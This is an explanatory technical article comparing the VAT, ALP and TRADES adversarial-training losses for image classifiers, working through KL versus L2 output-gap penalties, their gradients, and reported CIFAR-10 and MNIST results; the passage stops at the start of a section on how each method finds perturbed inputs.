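# ALP, TRADES and VAT: training losses that penalise the gap between clean and adversarial outputs

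## What the three losses add to ordinary training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT), adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and TRADES are methods of training a neural network to classify inputs, which in the experiments are nearly always images. Each keeps the ordinary training loss, or something close to it, and adds a penalty on how much the network's output changes when the input changes very slightly. Such small changes can make an ordinary network misclassify an input. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon once a faint, carefully computed pattern has been added to the image.

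VAT dates from 2015, ALP from March 2018 and TRADES from January 2019. Their formulas are so similar that later papers have sometimes mixed up the details.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

The panda image with the pattern added is an adversarial input, a version x' of a clean input x altered within a small allowed distance to change the network's output. This distance is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Without this limit, replacing the panda with a gibbon would also count as an adversarial change.

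Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting all of them by 0.031 gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in L∞ and about 1.7 in L2. Shifting a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, which is sixteen times an L∞ budget of 0.031 but only half an L2 budget of 1.

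On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly use an L∞ budget of 0.031, roughly 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they often allow 0.3.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier of this kind computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

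pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network chooses among cat, dog and horse, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits (2, 1, 0). Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary training compares the probabilities with the true label y using the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct class is minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability. The loss here is about 0.41, and it would be 0 if the network gave "cat" a probability of 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the labelled examples.

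If an attacker alters the photograph so that the logits become (1, 2, 0), the probability of "cat" drops to 0.24, "dog" becomes the top prediction, and the cross-entropy rises to 1.41. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this because it evaluates the loss only at the clean input x.

### PGD and PGD adversarial training

Attackers find x' with the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights downhill. An attack holds the weights still, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels uphill. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss despite the word "descent", repeats one update many times:

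x' ← Proj( x' + η · sign(∇ cross-entropy(p(x'), y)) )

The sign function reduces the gradient to +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the step size η. Proj then brings the result back to the nearest point within ε of x. The search usually starts from a random point within ε of x. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) notes that gradient attacks like this can reduce the accuracy of a network with only ordinary training to 0%.

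If an attack can find x', training can use it. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the idea back to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2014 trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues later put PGD inside the training loop, and their version became the benchmark for most later work. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum:

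minimise over the weights the average of [ max over x' within ε of x of cross-entropy(p(x'), y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step on the resulting x' then lowers the loss there. The clean input serves only as the centre of the search. The method is slow because each PGD step needs a full backward pass through the network. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), who introduced ALP in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, estimate that k steps multiply the training time by roughly k.

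Natural accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may replace each input x with any x' within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because x itself lies within the budget, and the two are equal when ε = 0. Researchers cannot try every x', so they run a particular attack, usually one with full knowledge of the network, and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore overestimates robust accuracy.

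### Penalising the gap

PGD adversarial training teaches a network to classify a perturbed image of a cat as a cat. As Kannan and colleagues point out, it doesn't teach the network that the perturbed image x' is more similar to the photograph it came from than to other photographs of cats.

A gap penalty adds that signal by comparing the network's output on x with its output on x' and increasing the loss when they differ, whatever the label. The label term of the loss specifies the correct answer for labelled inputs, and the gap penalty extends that answer to the surrounding inputs. The penalty cannot work by itself, because a network that returns the same probabilities for every input has a gap of zero but is useless as a classifier.

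This property was earlier called smoothness. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* because they believed that the outputs of good models vary smoothly with their inputs. People had long tried to smooth networks by adding random noise to the training inputs, but random noise smooths equally in all directions. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, cites earlier findings that networks smoothed this way often remain particularly vulnerable in one direction. For that reason, VAT, ALP and TRADES all measure the gap at an adversarially chosen x'.

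To measure it, VAT and TRADES use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(p‖p') = Σ p · log(p/p'), summed over the classes

It is zero only when p and p' are equal, and it is asymmetric: swapping p and p' generally changes the value.

Miyato and colleagues work out the penalty's effect in the simplest models, which helps explain its effect in others. In linear regression, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean θ·x and variance σ², where θ is the vector of weights. Moving x by r moves the mean by θ·r, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is (θ·r)²/(2σ²). For r of length ε, this is largest when r is parallel to θ, so the penalty is ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²). Statisticians have long used penalties of this kind, which discourage large weights, to reduce overfitting.

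For logistic regression with two classes, the penalty is approximately ½ · q(1 − q) · ε²‖θ‖², where q is the predicted probability of one class. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the two classes have equal predicted probability and about 0.01 when one class has a predicted probability of 99%. The penalty therefore comes mainly from training inputs close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and training can reduce it by moving the boundary away from them.

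### The three objectives in one notation

Write z(x) for the logits on x, p(x) for the probabilities, and CE(x) for the cross-entropy between p(x) and the true label. Per example, the three losses are:

VAT: CE(x) + α · KL(p(x)‖p(x'))

ALP: CE(x) + CE(x') + λ · L2 loss between z(x) and z(x')

TRADES: CE(x) + (1/λ) · KL(p(x)‖p(x'))

The table sets out their parts, with PGD adversarial training for comparison. The weights are values that the original experiments used.

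| Method | Label term | Gap measure | Search for x' | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Cross-entropy on x' | None | PGD on the label loss | None |
| VAT | Cross-entropy on x, labelled inputs only | KL between probabilities | Fast approximate search on the KL gap, without the label; L2 budget | α = 1 |
| ALP | Cross-entropy on x and on x' | L2 loss between logits | PGD on the label loss; L∞ budget | λ = 1 (MNIST), 0.5 (SVHN, photographed house numbers) |
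| TRADES | Cross-entropy on x | KL between probabilities | PGD on the KL gap; L∞ budget in the main experiments | 1/λ = 1 or 6 |

The weights in different rows are not comparable. In the cat example, where the logits move from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), the KL divergence is 0.42 and the squared L2 distance between the logits is 2, so a weight of 1 penalises that pair much more in ALP than in VAT. TRADES also divides its penalty by λ, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Many later papers avoid this confusion by writing β for 1/λ.

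VAT and TRADES have the same formula, apart from the letter used for the weight. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) notes the resemblance when it describes TRADES. However, the two methods train differently. VAT averages its penalty over unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones, and it treats the clean output p(x) as a fixed target, so the gradient passes only through p(x') and each training step pulls p(x') towards p(x). Miyato and colleagues adopted the fixed target in 2015 because it gave better results on test data. In the TRADES algorithm, the gradient passes through both outputs, so each can move towards the other.

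The original TRADES paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), writes the penalty as a general loss between the two outputs and names cross-entropy, rather than KL, as its choice. Cross-entropy between two distributions equals the entropy of p(x), a measure of how undecided the clean prediction is, plus KL(p(x)‖p(x')). The clean prediction is fixed while the attack searches for x', so the entropy is constant and both versions lead to the same x'. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) makes this reduction and adds that the code Zhang and colleagues released runs the search on the KL divergence. The two versions would differ in the weight update, where a literal cross-entropy penalty would also push the network towards more confident clean predictions. Later work uses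 the KL form. *SORA* (2026), for example, states TRADES with KL(p(x)‖p(x')) and sets 1/λ to 6.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues and *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) reverse the order inside the KL divergence, putting the adversarial distribution first. This changes the penalty because KL is asymmetric, though Zhang and colleagues expressly allow swapping the two outputs.

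Some later papers misdescribe ALP more seriously. Kannan and colleagues define the penalty on logits, but *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes it as an L2 difference between softmax outputs, and *Bridged Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as an L2 distance between probabilities. That version discards information, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* correctly describes the penalty as the mean squared error between the clean and adversarial logits. Kannan and colleagues chose L2 for convenience, and mention that an L1 or Huber loss, two other standard measures of numerical difference, might work as well.

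### Where the L2 in VAT belongs

A common summary groups VAT with ALP as methods that penalise an L2 distance between outputs. For VAT this is wrong. The 2017 paper by Miyato and colleagues defines the method with two formulas, here in the notation used above:

penalty = D( p(x), p(x + r) )

r = the perturbation with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that makes D as large as possible

D stands for any non-negative measure of divergence between two distributions, and the paper uses the KL divergence in its experiments. The 2015 paper has no general D and uses KL directly in the definition. The L2 norm appears only in the second formula, where it limits the length of the input perturbation r.

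Kannan and colleagues, comparing ALP with VAT, also describe VAT's penalty as a KL divergence on output probabilities, and *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) presents D as a general divergence for which Miyato and colleagues chose KL. The mistaken idea that VAT used a Euclidean distance may come from *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), which writes VAT with a Euclidean distance between outputs "for simplicity" and adds that other divergences would be straightforward. A Euclidean version fits the general template of 2017, but it did not produce VAT's published results.

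### What each method was for

Miyato and colleagues developed VAT to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples closely and do worse on new ones. They wanted lower error on ordinary test inputs, especially where labels are scarce. Two of their 2015 experiments used 16 training points each, and in 2017 they trained on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 4,000 images. The penalty suits this setting because it uses the network's current prediction in place of a label, which is why the method is called "virtual". The 2017 paper also examines how well the trained networks withstand VAT's own perturbations, but only as a side question. VAT was not designed as a defence against a determined attacker, and its results on test error are not evidence that it works as one.

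Kannan and colleagues at Google Brain developed ALP when PGD adversarial training had held up on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but nobody had made it work on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Earlier defences on ImageNet failed on about 99% of images under strong multi-step attacks. The team first scaled up PGD adversarial training, using 53 machines with one graphics processor each and about six days of training, and then added the logit penalty. Their baseline differed from that of Madry and colleagues because it trained on clean and adversarial inputs together, which they found improved accuracy on clean images. ALP inherited its double label term from this baseline. They also tried VAT as a defence on MNIST. It improved on PGD adversarial training, but ALP did better in every setting they reported comparing, so they pursued ALP.

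TRADES came out of a theoretical question about how much accuracy on clean inputs a classifier must give up to become robust. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some x' within the budget causes a mistake, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error counts the clean inputs that the network misclassifies. Boundary error counts those that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The label term in TRADES targets natural error, the KL term targets boundary error, and 1/λ sets the trade-off between them. PGD adversarial training has no such control because it combines both errors in a single loss at x'. Zhang and colleagues also objected that the penalties in VAT and ALP lacked theoretical guarantees, and they derived the TRADES penalty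 from an upper bound on the robust error.

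## How L2 and KL measure the output gap differently

ALP's L2 penalty on logits and the KL penalty in VAT and TRADES both depend on the clean logits z and the adversarial logits z', because softmax computes the clean and adversarial probabilities, p and p', from them. The perturbation changes the logits by Δz = z' − z. ALP's penalty is ‖Δz‖², the sum of the squared changes over all classes, up to a constant factor that λ can absorb. KL depends on the clean prediction p as well as Δz, which causes most of the differences below.

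### KL when the logits change a little

The logarithm of a softmax probability has a simple form, log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), where A(z) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Putting this into the definition of KL gives an exact expression:

KL(p‖p') = A(z') − A(z) − p·Δz

Here p·Δz is the average change in the logits, with each class weighted by its clean probability. The first derivatives of A are the probabilities p. Its second derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else. The Taylor expansion of A(z') around z begins with A(z) + p·Δz, and the exact expression subtracts both of these terms. For small Δz, that leaves the second-order term:

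KL(p‖p') ≈ ½ · Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz

The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes, again with each class weighted by its clean probability. The same quantity can also take the form of a sum over pairs of classes:

KL(p‖p') ≈ ½ · Σ pᵢpⱼ(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)², summed over pairs of classes

With two classes, the only pair has weight q(1 − q), the factor in the logistic regression penalty that Miyato and colleagues derived. ALP's penalty has the same quadratic form but with the identity matrix in the middle, so it penalises logit changes of the same length equally in every direction.

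The pair formula contains only differences between logit changes. If a perturbation raises every logit by the same amount, all the differences are zero and so is KL. This holds exactly, for shifts of any size, because softmax divides out a common factor. The squared L2 distance does register the shift. For K classes with mean logit change m, it splits into two parts:

‖Δz‖² = K·m² + Σ(Δzᵢ − m)²

The first part does not affect the probabilities, the predicted class or the cross-entropy, but ALP still penalises it. Miyato and colleagues count a broader version of KL's invariance among the advantages of VAT. Their penalty depends only on the output distribution, so reparametrising the model does not change it. They contrast this with the usual penalties on the size of the weights, whose effect in a deep network depends on the current weights of the other layers.

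The pair formula also weights each difference by pᵢpⱼ. When the clean prediction gives one class almost all the probability, every such product is small, and KL is nearly flat around z. KL also barely changes when the logits of two improbable classes shift relative to each other. This difference from L2 matters most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For a clearly recognisable cat, nearly all the terms in ALP's sum are for classes such as teapots and trucks, and each counts as much as the term for the cat.

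A small squared L2 distance guarantees a small KL. Under any probabilities, the variance of a set of numbers is at most a quarter of its squared range, and the squared range of Δz is at most 2‖Δz‖². This bounds the second-order term at every point on the line from z to z', so KL(p‖p') ≤ ¼‖Δz‖² for changes of any size. A small KL does not guarantee a small L2 distance, because KL can be zero while the L2 distance is arbitrarily large.

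### Numerical cases with three classes

The table shows both measures for four changes in the logits. KL is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The last column gives the small-change estimate derived above.

| Clean logits | Adversarial logits | Squared L2 | KL | Estimate of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.364 | 0.328 |
| (8, 0, 0) | (7, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 |
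| (1, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 3) | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) | 128 | 7.99 | 0.05 |

Changing the logits from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes the predicted class. The clean probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The log-sum-exp A has the same value at both points, so KL reduces to −p·Δz, which is 0.576 − 0.212 = 0.364.

The change from (8, 0, 0) to (7, 1, 0) has the same Δz, (−1, 1, 0), so the squared L2 distance is again 2. But the probability of the top class only falls from 0.9993 to 0.9966. In the exact formula, A(z') − A(z) is −0.9973 and p·Δz is −0.9990, so the KL is about 0.0017. This is more than 200 times smaller than the KL for the undecided prediction, while ALP penalises both changes equally.

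Changing the logits from (1, 0, 0) to (4, 3, 3) adds 3 to each one. The probabilities stay the same, so KL is zero. The squared L2 distance is 3 × 9 = 27, over thirteen times the squared distance for the change that reversed the prediction.

L2 penalises a drop in the top logit's lead over the runner-up long before the probabilities change noticeably. Between (8, 0, 0) and (7, 1, 0), for example, that lead falls from 8 to 6, and a slightly larger perturbation might reduce it further. KL may still look like the better measure in these cases because it follows the probabilities the classifier outputs.

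### The gradients that training receives

A penalty affects the network only through its gradient. With respect to the adversarial logits z', the gradients are:

KL(p‖p'): p' − p

‖Δz‖²: 2(z' − z)

Each component of the KL gradient is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, whereas the L2 gradient has no upper limit.

For the change from (8, 0, 0) to (7, 1, 0), the KL gradient is about (−0.0027, 0.0021, 0.0006), while the L2 gradient is (−2, 2, 0). KL saturates here, meaning its gradient nearly vanishes, because both predictions give nearly all the probability to the same class.

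KL does not saturate when the model confidently assigns the adversarial input to another class. Changing the logits from (8, 0, 0) to (0, 8, 0) gives a KL of 7.99 and a gradient of about (−0.999, 0.999, 0), close to the largest possible. The small-change estimate of 0.05 is far too low here because it uses only the curvature at the clean logits. KL therefore still penalises a successful attack on a confident prediction, even though it is flat around that prediction.

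The two penalties also grow at different rates. Doubling the logits in this last case, to (16, 0, 0) and (0, 16, 0), doubles KL to about 16 but quadruples the squared L2 distance to 512. The L2 gradient doubles, while the KL gradient hardly changes. A few badly misclassified adversarial inputs can therefore dominate a batch under ALP but not under KL. The Huber loss, which Kannan and colleagues mentioned as a possible substitute, would limit this effect because it grows only linearly for large differences.

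With respect to the clean logits z, the gradients are:

KL(p‖p'): −(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz

‖Δz‖²: −2Δz

The first line has the same form as the small-change formula, but it is exact for changes of any size. Because the matrix contains only clean probabilities, the gradient on the clean logits is small whenever the clean prediction is confident, unless the logit changes are enormous. For the change from (8, 0, 0) to (0, 8, 0), it is about (0.008, −0.005, −0.003), and the gradient on the adversarial logits is over a hundred times larger. When the clean prediction is uncertain, as in the change from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the clean gradient is (0.366, −0.289, −0.077), and the two gradients are similar in size. With squared L2, the gradients on the two outputs are always equal in size and opposite in direction.

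### The direction of the KL divergence

KL(p‖p') averages log(p/p') over the classes, weighted by the clean probabilities p. It is large when the adversarial prediction gives little probability to a class that is likely under the clean prediction. KL(p'‖p) averages log(p'/p), weighted by the adversarial probabilities p', and is large when the adversarial prediction gives substantial probability to a class that is very unlikely under the clean prediction.

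For clean probabilities p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and adversarial probabilities p' = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), KL(p‖p') is 0.62 and KL(p'‖p) is 1.57. Swapping the clean and adversarial predictions swaps the two KL values. When the predictions are very close, the order of the arguments makes almost no difference, because both versions have the same second-order term.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for a confident misclassification. When the logits change from (8, 0, 0) to (0, 8, 0), both directions have the same value, 7.99. However, the gradient of KL(p'‖p) is only about 0.008 on the adversarial logits and close to ±1 on the clean logits, while KL(p‖p') has the reverse. Training a network on KL(p'‖p) through both outputs would therefore mainly move its correct clean prediction towards the wrong class. If training held the clean prediction fixed, KL(p'‖p) would give almost no gradient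 for this input.

VAT and TRADES avoid this by putting the clean distribution first in the KL divergence. Some papers print the TRADES formula with the arguments reversed, and implementing that version literally weakens the correction on the inputs where the attack has worked best.

### Fixing the clean prediction or training both outputs

Miyato and colleagues use notation that shows the target is fixed. They compute the clean distribution with θ̂, the weights at the current training step, and the adversarial distribution with θ, the weights that the step will update. They argue that the clean prediction is a reasonable target because it should be close to the true distribution when the network has been trained on many labelled examples.

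ALP computes both the clean and adversarial logits with the same trainable weights, so its gradient passes through both. Kannan and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, and describe knowledge as passing from clean inputs to adversarial ones "and vice versa". TRADES also trains both outputs, but with KL the effect on the clean output depends on how confident the clean prediction is. TRADES can reduce the gap by moving an uncertain clean prediction towards the adversarial one, but when the clean prediction is confident, it behaves much like VAT, which uses a fixed target.

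Moving the clean output towards the adversarial output can be harmful if the adversarial output is wrong. For a labelled input, the label term pulls the clean prediction back towards the correct class. An unlabelled input has no label term, so treating the clean output as a fixed target is more attractive for VAT, which can train on unlabelled inputs, than for ALP or TRADES.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give a result that connects the KL and L2 penalties. They prove that the KL loss is equivalent to the sum of two other losses, a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels, meaning labels that spread probability over several classes. The gradients above show where the two parts come from. The gradient on the adversarial logits, p' − p, is the gradient of a cross-entropy that uses p as its target. The gradient on the clean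 logits is that of

½ · Σ pᵢpⱼ(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)², summed over pairs of classes

when one treats the weights pᵢpⱼ and the adversarial logits as constants. This is the pair formula again, and it now gives an exact gradient instead of an approximate value. KL thus contains a squared penalty on logit differences, but a confident clean prediction makes its weights very small.

VAT holds the clean prediction fixed, which removes the squared-error part because that part acts only on the clean logits. Only the cross-entropy part remains. The squared-error part also disappears in ordinary distillation, where the teacher network doesn't change. Cui and colleagues regard this as a weakness of KL and modify the loss so that the squared error contributes throughout training.

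### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the logits

A network can reduce a gap penalty by making its clean and adversarial outputs more alike or by making all its logits smaller. Multiplying every logit by γ multiplies the squared L2 distance by γ², so halving the logits cuts ALP's penalty to a quarter, even though the angle between the clean and adversarial logit vectors is unchanged. Cross-entropy counteracts this shrinking, because a low loss requires the correct class's logit to exceed the others by a wide margin.

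KL also goes to zero as the logits do, but it can rise along the way. Halving (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) lowers KL from 0.364 to 0.089, about a quarter of its original value. Dividing (8, 0, 0) and (7, 1, 0) by four, to (2, 0, 0) and (1.75, 0.25, 0), raises KL from 0.0017 to 0.015, because the predictions lose the confidence that made KL insensitive to the logit gap. Doubling the same logits instead lowers KL to about 0.000006. When the clean and adversarial predictions agree, a network can therefore reduce a KL penalty by becoming more confident. Scaling up the logits always increases a squared L2 penalty if there is already a gap.

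In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) argued that much of ALP's benefit came from shrinking the logits. A successful perturbation lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. On the adversarial input, ALP pushes these logits back in the opposite direction. The cross-entropy on x' already does this, typically with a loss about ten times as large. ALP's new effect is on the clean input, where it lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, making the prediction less extreme.

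They also expanded the penalty algebraically:

‖z − z'‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·z' + ‖z'‖²

The first and last terms penalise large logits directly, and only the middle term pairs the clean logits with the adversarial ones. But the expansion doesn't prove that ALP shrinks logits, because when z and z' are equal, the three terms cancel and the penalty is zero however large the logits are. Experiments are needed to tell whether training reduces the penalty by aligning the logits or by shrinking them.

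In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, ALP reduced the output gap at least partly by shrinking the logits. The variance of the logits on clean test images was 8.31 after PGD adversarial training and 4.02 after ALP. To test how much this shrinkage contributed to ALP's robustness, they added a direct penalty on the size of the logits, which Kannan and colleagues had called logit squeezing, to PGD adversarial training. At its best strength, the penalty gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement against a ten-step PGD attack. Adding the same penalty to ALP made ALP worse at every strength they tried, as one would expect if ALP already shrinks the logits enough.

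They then separated the two effects by using the cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial distributions for the pairing and adding an adjustable penalty on ‖z‖² + ‖z'‖² to shrink the logits. This combination raised robust accuracy against ten-step PGD by 1.9 percentage points over ALP, which uses squared L2 on logits. They noted that the cross-entropy can also mildly shrink the logits when the outputs differ a lot and mildly expand them when the outputs are close, as in the KL examples above.

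Their full method, LRM, also blends training images and uses label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the wrong ones. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03. SPSA is an attack that works without access to the network's gradients, and its results come from 1,000 test images.

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
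|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Label smoothing on clean images only | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

ALP leads PGD adversarial training by 3.2 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.7 points, or seven of the 1,000 images, under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen concluded that ALP and LRM probably interfere with gradient attacks to some extent, though they believed that a real gain remained. The label-smoothing result gives more reason for caution. Smoothing reduced the range of the logits from about 20 to 1.2, and the resulting network looked fairly robust under 20 attack steps but lost most of that accuracy under 1,000. An experiment that used ten attack steps and attributed half of ALP's gain to smaller logits may therefore have partly measured how hard the network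 is to attack rather than how robust it is.

### Why ALP may have beaten VAT on MNIST

Kannan and colleagues chose ALP over VAT based on a comparison on MNIST, in which ALP did better than both VAT and a version of VAT with the two distributions swapped inside KL. They published no accuracies for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

One of their two possible explanations is that the gradients of KL can saturate. The gradients derived above make this plausible for both directions of KL, though not for exactly the same inputs. MNIST is easy, and trained networks are usually confident on it, so KL(p‖p') would give little gradient on the many images where the adversarial prediction still agrees with the clean one. ALP would keep pulling the logits together on all of these images. KL(p'‖p) saturates on them too, and its gradient with respect to the adversarial logits also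 vanishes when x' is confidently misclassified.

The other explanation is shift invariance. ALP encourages the clean and adversarial logits to have the same mean, and KL does not. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that matching the means adds no information to the output probabilities, but thought it might affect training. This could happen only indirectly, through weights that influence both the mean of the logits and their differences. Subtracting the mean from each logit vector before computing the L2 distance would test this idea, because it would make ALP's penalty shift-invariant and change nothing else.

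Summers and Dinneen's results suggest a third explanation, that ALP did better because it shrank the logits. The methods also choose perturbations differently, as VAT searches for the one that maximises KL while ALP uses PGD on the label loss. The comparison is evidence that ALP worked better than VAT on MNIST against the attacks of early 2018, but it doesn't isolate the effect of measuring the gap with L2 distance between logits.

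### Later comparisons of the two measures

Distillation allows a cleaner comparison because the measure can vary while everything else stays the same. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, trained small student networks to match the outputs of larger teachers. The usual loss is KL between softened probabilities, computed by dividing all logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. They showed that minimising this loss mainly matches the logits when τ is high and the predicted label when τ is near zero.

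The expansion of KL explains the high-temperature end. As τ grows, the softened probabilities approach 1/K for each of the K classes, and the penalty approaches

KL ≈ (1/(2Kτ²)) · Σ(Δzᵢ − m)²

where Δz is now the difference between the student's and the teacher's logits, and m is its mean. This is the squared L2 distance without the common shift. Temperature thus turns KL gradually into something close to ALP's measure. Kim and colleagues found that closer logit matching generally went with better performance, and that a plain squared error on the logits outperformed KL. KL with a small τ had an advantage when some training labels were wrong, because it lessened their effect.

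That result favours squared error, but the advantage may not carry over from distillation to ALP. A teacher's logits contain information that the student lacks, including the teacher's estimates of how similar the wrong classes are. In ALP, both outputs come from the same network, which can reduce the penalty by changing either output or by shrinking both.

In adversarial training, more recent work has moved towards KL or mixtures. Cui and colleagues split the KL loss into a squared-error part and a cross-entropy part, then changed the weights on the squared error and kept it active where an ordinary KL loss would stop the gradient. They also added class-wide information to reduce the influence of individual examples. They report the best robustness at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. Because their loss keeps both parts, its success does not favour one measure over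 the other.

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) comes closer to directly replacing L2 with KL. It starts from FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared L2 distance between the model's outputs under the attack's initial and final perturbations. It replaces this distance with a weighted sum of KL in both directions, with weights of 50 and 20 on CIFAR-10. A second version adds a third KL term that pulls the final adversarial output towards the clean one.

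The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, at each method's best point in training. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks, including one that uses no gradients. ResNet-18 is a smaller image network than WideResNet-34-10.

| Network and penalty | Natural accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, squared L2 | 81.58% | 55.31% | 49.51% |
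| ResNet-18, two-way KL | 81.43% | 56.13% | 49.73% |
| ResNet-18, two-way KL and clean term | 80.08% | 56.83% | 49.86% |
| WideResNet-34-10, squared L2 | 81.27% | 59.18% | 52.36% |
| WideResNet-34-10, two-way KL | 84.43% | 60.26% | 52.79% |
| WideResNet-34-10, two-way KL and clean term | 83.43% | 60.60% | 53.04% |

Replacing squared L2 with two-way KL improved robust accuracy on ResNet-18 by 0.82 points under PGD but by only 0.22 points under AutoAttack, which is 22 of the 10,000 test images. Two training runs of the same method could easily differ by that much. On WideResNet-34-10, the gain under AutoAttack was 0.43 points, and natural accuracy rose by about 3 points.

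On the larger network, at a budget of 16/255, the best network saved during training with the squared L2 penalty had 34.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.70% for two-way KL and 34.59% for two-way KL with the clean term added. By the end of training, the L2 version had dropped to 26.67%, while the KL versions still had 33.25% and 34.32%. At a budget of 8/255, the L2 version fell from 52.36% to 40.25%, and neither KL version lost accuracy. The measures therefore differ little under AutoAttack when the best network is saved during training, but KL was clearly safer in this experiment when the final network was used.

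The experiment also shows how hard it is to compare measures at equal strength. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Liu and Ojha used weights of 1,200 and 700 instead of 50 and 20. When a measure needs weights more than twenty times as large on another dataset, it can look weak or strong depending on how carefully it is tuned. On CIFAR-100, two-way KL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.86% to 27.27%, while natural accuracy fell from 56.27% to 56.08%.

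*D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures. It trains a small guide network on clean images alongside a larger target network on adversarial ones. Its baseline, Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training, links the networks with a squared error between the guide's clean logits and the target's adversarial logits. D2R keeps this squared error and adds α times the KL divergence from the guide's clean distribution to the target's adversarial distribution. A further term, with weight β, penalises the absolute difference between the two directions of KL on clean inputs. This term is zero whenever the two KL values are equal, even if the distributions differ, so unlike an ordinary symmetric KL, it doesn't measure the gap between them.

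In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with β at 1, raising α from 0 to 30 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.80% to 53.87%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.35% to 85.87%, although they write that both accuracies rise with α. With α still at 30, increasing β to 20 raised both slightly, to 54.04% under AutoAttack and 86.00% on clean images.

Liu and colleagues added a KL term to the squared error because they consider KL highly sensitive to subtle changes in probability, and this sensitivity might explain the gain in robustness. But raising α from 0 to 30 also makes the whole penalty much heavier, which can increase robustness and reduce natural accuracy whichever measure is used. To separate the two explanations, one would need to train without the KL term and raise the weight on the squared error until natural accuracy falls to the same 86%.

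## How each method finds the perturbed input

All three methods use gradients to find x'. ALP uses the gradient of the label loss, while VAT and TRADES use the gradient of the KL gap. When x' = x, the two predictions are identical, so the KL gap is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for the first step.

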